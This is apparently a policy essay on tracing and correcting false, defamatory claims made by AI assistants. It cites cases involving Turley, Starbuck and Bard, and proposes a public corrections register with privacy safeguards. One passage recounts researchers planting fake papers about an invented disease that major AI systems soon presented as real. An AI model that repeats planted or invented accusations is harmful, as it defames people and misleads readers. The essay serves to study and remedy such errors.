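An AI claim is harder to trace than a scientific paper because it has no title or reference number, and people who repeat it often don't say where they got it. But a retracted paper spreads largely through other people's papers, whereas the AI system itself may produce most copies of the claim about the roofer. The provider may therefore be able to prevent most new copies by stopping the system from making the claim, which a journal can't do for a retracted paper. People also have less reason to repeat the claim than a researcher has to cite a paper that supports her argument. The 5% figure from science is therefore a reason to worry about the copies that remain, but it shouldn't be used to predict what will happen to AI claims in general.

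Some copies of a false claim are in emails, reports and posts that the provider can't edit. The user who received the claim from the AI can often edit them, or can at least write to the same people again. A private notice to that user could include a sentence to forward, such as "The AI assistant I quoted has withdrawn its claim about the firm."

Copies on the provider's own website are easier to correct. In 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and made discoverable, until OpenAI withdrew the option to make them discoverable. A provider can add a correction to a shared conversation or take it down, and ask search engines to update their copies.

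Copies can also return through other AI systems. In April 2023, law professor Jonathan Turley wrote an article in USA Today about the allegation that ChatGPT had invented against him. ChatGPT then stopped naming him in response to the original prompt, but when Washington Post journalists gave that prompt to Microsoft's Bing, it repeated the false allegation. According to Oremus, a reporter at the Post, Bing cited Turley's own article, which said the allegation was false. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) quotes the Post as saying that Bing ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. So a fix in one product did not protect Turley from another built on the same company's technology.

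The Verge had reported a similar loop a few weeks earlier. Bing said that Google had shut down its chatbot Bard, citing a news article about Bard making the same false statement. Bard had taken the claim from a joke on a forum. Newer systems are presumably better at recognising a denial or a joke.

A more recent example involves the figure of 2.8 million users in Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. Google's AI produced the figure and may well have made it up. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. Its entry *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* states as fact that the false statements "were shown to millions of users". The figure presumably reached the monitor through news reports of the lawsuit.

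In an experiment in early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, published two blog posts and two fake papers about bixonimania, a disease they had invented, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Major AI systems were presenting it as real within weeks, and peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake papers, according to Library Learning Space. One journal posted a retraction notice that mentioned a reference to "a fictitious disease" after Nature contacted it, Futurism reports. The researchers planted this falsehood, but an AI system's error could spread the same way if somebody posted it on a blog.

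Once other companies have trained models on a page that repeats the claim, the original provider can't remove the claim from those models. It can only publish the correction in a form those companies can use.

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, create copies of false claims that people may never read. Suppose a housing association uses an agent to shortlist contractors. The agent finds the claim about the fine and marks the firm "not eligible" in a spreadsheet without giving a reason. Next year another agent reads the spreadsheet. Correcting the answer about the fine would not change the spreadsheet. If the provider's log includes the agent's actions, the notice should tell the housing association which files the agent changed after it found the claim. Otherwise the association would have to check its own records, so agents should record the reason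 and source for any decision that counts against someone.

### What a corrections register would contain

Retraction notices are scattered across publishers' websites, and one reason that researchers and software can check them at all is that Retraction Watch, a news site, collected them in a database. Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, now distributes it. AI claims have no equivalent. A full entry for the roofing firm might look like this:

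| Field | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 412 | Keeps a claim that returns under the same entry |
| Claim | A court fined the firm for fraud | States the proposition, so that it covers any wording |
| Finding | No basis in court records or news reports | Separates unsupported claims from those proved false |
| Products and dates | Chat assistant, September to March | Tells people which answers to doubt |
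| Likely origin | Invented by the model | Suggests whether other systems may have the same problem |
| Recurrence rate before the fix | 12 of 400 probes (3%) | Indicates how many people received the claim |
| Recurrence rate after the fix | 0 of 3,000 probes (probably below 0.1%) | Shows whether the fix worked |
| Fix | Claim filter, then a rule that accusations need a source | Lets others learn what lasts |
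| Notices | 1,060 sent, 420 opened | Shows how many recipients the provider reached |

The provider should repeat the test whenever it releases a new model. Outsiders could then see which kinds of fix survive an upgrade, which is almost impossible now. If the assistant starts generating the claim that the firm is facing prosecution, the provider should link the new entry to the old one. Such a link would have helped Wolf River.

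The register also needs a form that software can read, with the finding in its own field. A web page saying "The claim that a court fined this firm is false" isn't enough, because an AI system can take the accusation from a denial, as Bing did with Turley's article. The register could build on ClaimReview, a format fact-checkers already have that puts the claim and the verdict in separate fields.

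If every assistant blocked the claims listed in a register shared between providers, a fraudster could suppress a true accusation everywhere by getting it listed once. Other providers should therefore treat an entry as a reason to check their own sources before repeating an accusation. The register should let anyone with evidence challenge an entry, and mark wrong entries as withdrawn instead of deleting them.

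### What existing databases record

The OECD's monitor is the closest thing to a public record of AI errors, but it relies on news coverage, so it misses claims that no journalist reports. It is also designed to track incidents, not correct them. Its entry on Starbuck has fields for the industry and the type of harm, but none for how often the claim recurs, what Google did about it or whether anyone notified the people who received it.

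The EU's database of moderation decisions has nearly the opposite strengths. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict something a user posted. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the grounds for it and whether software made the decision. The database holds billions of entries, so a register of AI claims could handle the number of complaints.

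Platforms must leave personal data out of these entries, and the database doesn't reproduce the posts, so researchers can count how often a platform removes posts for defamation but can't tell whether a particular post was defamatory. An AI register that copied this design would have the same problem. A provider could report that a false claim had a recurrence rate of zero, and nobody outside the company could check, because they couldn't see the claim. The obligation to report is worth copying, but somebody outside the company has to be able to see the whole entry.

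### The risk of republishing the libel

A public list of false accusations can spread them, as existing records already do. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report that gives Turley's name and the full invented allegation, including a made-up newspaper quotation. The OECD's entry on Starbuck names him and repeats some of the accusations. The additional harm to both men is probably small because they had publicised their cases themselves, but it could be greater for the owner of the roofing firm, who has not.

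A public record can be informative without naming the subject of the false claim. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* explains that Grok falsely said a German association received government funding, but doesn't name the association, Campact. The public version of the roofing entry could say that an assistant falsely told people that a court had fined "a building contractor". It should leave out the town, since a small town may have only one roofer, and describe the accusation more broadly if the details would identify the firm.

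The full entry could then be available in three ways:

- The owner gets a private link to it, which search engines can't index, and can send it to a worried customer or a housing association.
- With the owner's consent, the register publishes the name. The owner can change their mind later, though copies of the page may survive.
- Auditors can open it and rerun some of the probes, which makes it harder for providers to report flattering numbers.

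Other AI providers also need the name, but sending them all a list of named people and accusations would be reckless, because one leak would publish every libel in the register. Replacing the names with hashes wouldn't help much, since anyone could hash the name of every roofer in the country and look for matches. Letting providers check one claim at a time would be safer. Before an assistant tells someone that a court fined Summit Roofing, its provider would send the name and the accusation to the register, which would return a notice that another provider had found no basis for the claim. The provider should leave out anything about the user, and the register should limit how many queries each provider can make and delete each query soon afterwards.

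Anonymous entries may mislead the neighbour who received the homeowner's email. If she searches the public register for Summit Roofing, she will find nothing, and she may take that as a sign that the fine was real. Every results page should therefore carry a notice that most entries don't show names. If she asks an assistant instead, its provider can check the accusation against the register before answering, provided that the owner has agreed to such checks. Some owners will refuse because they don't want any database to connect their name with fraud. They should be free to do so, even though refusing makes it more likely that another company's assistant will repeat the claim.
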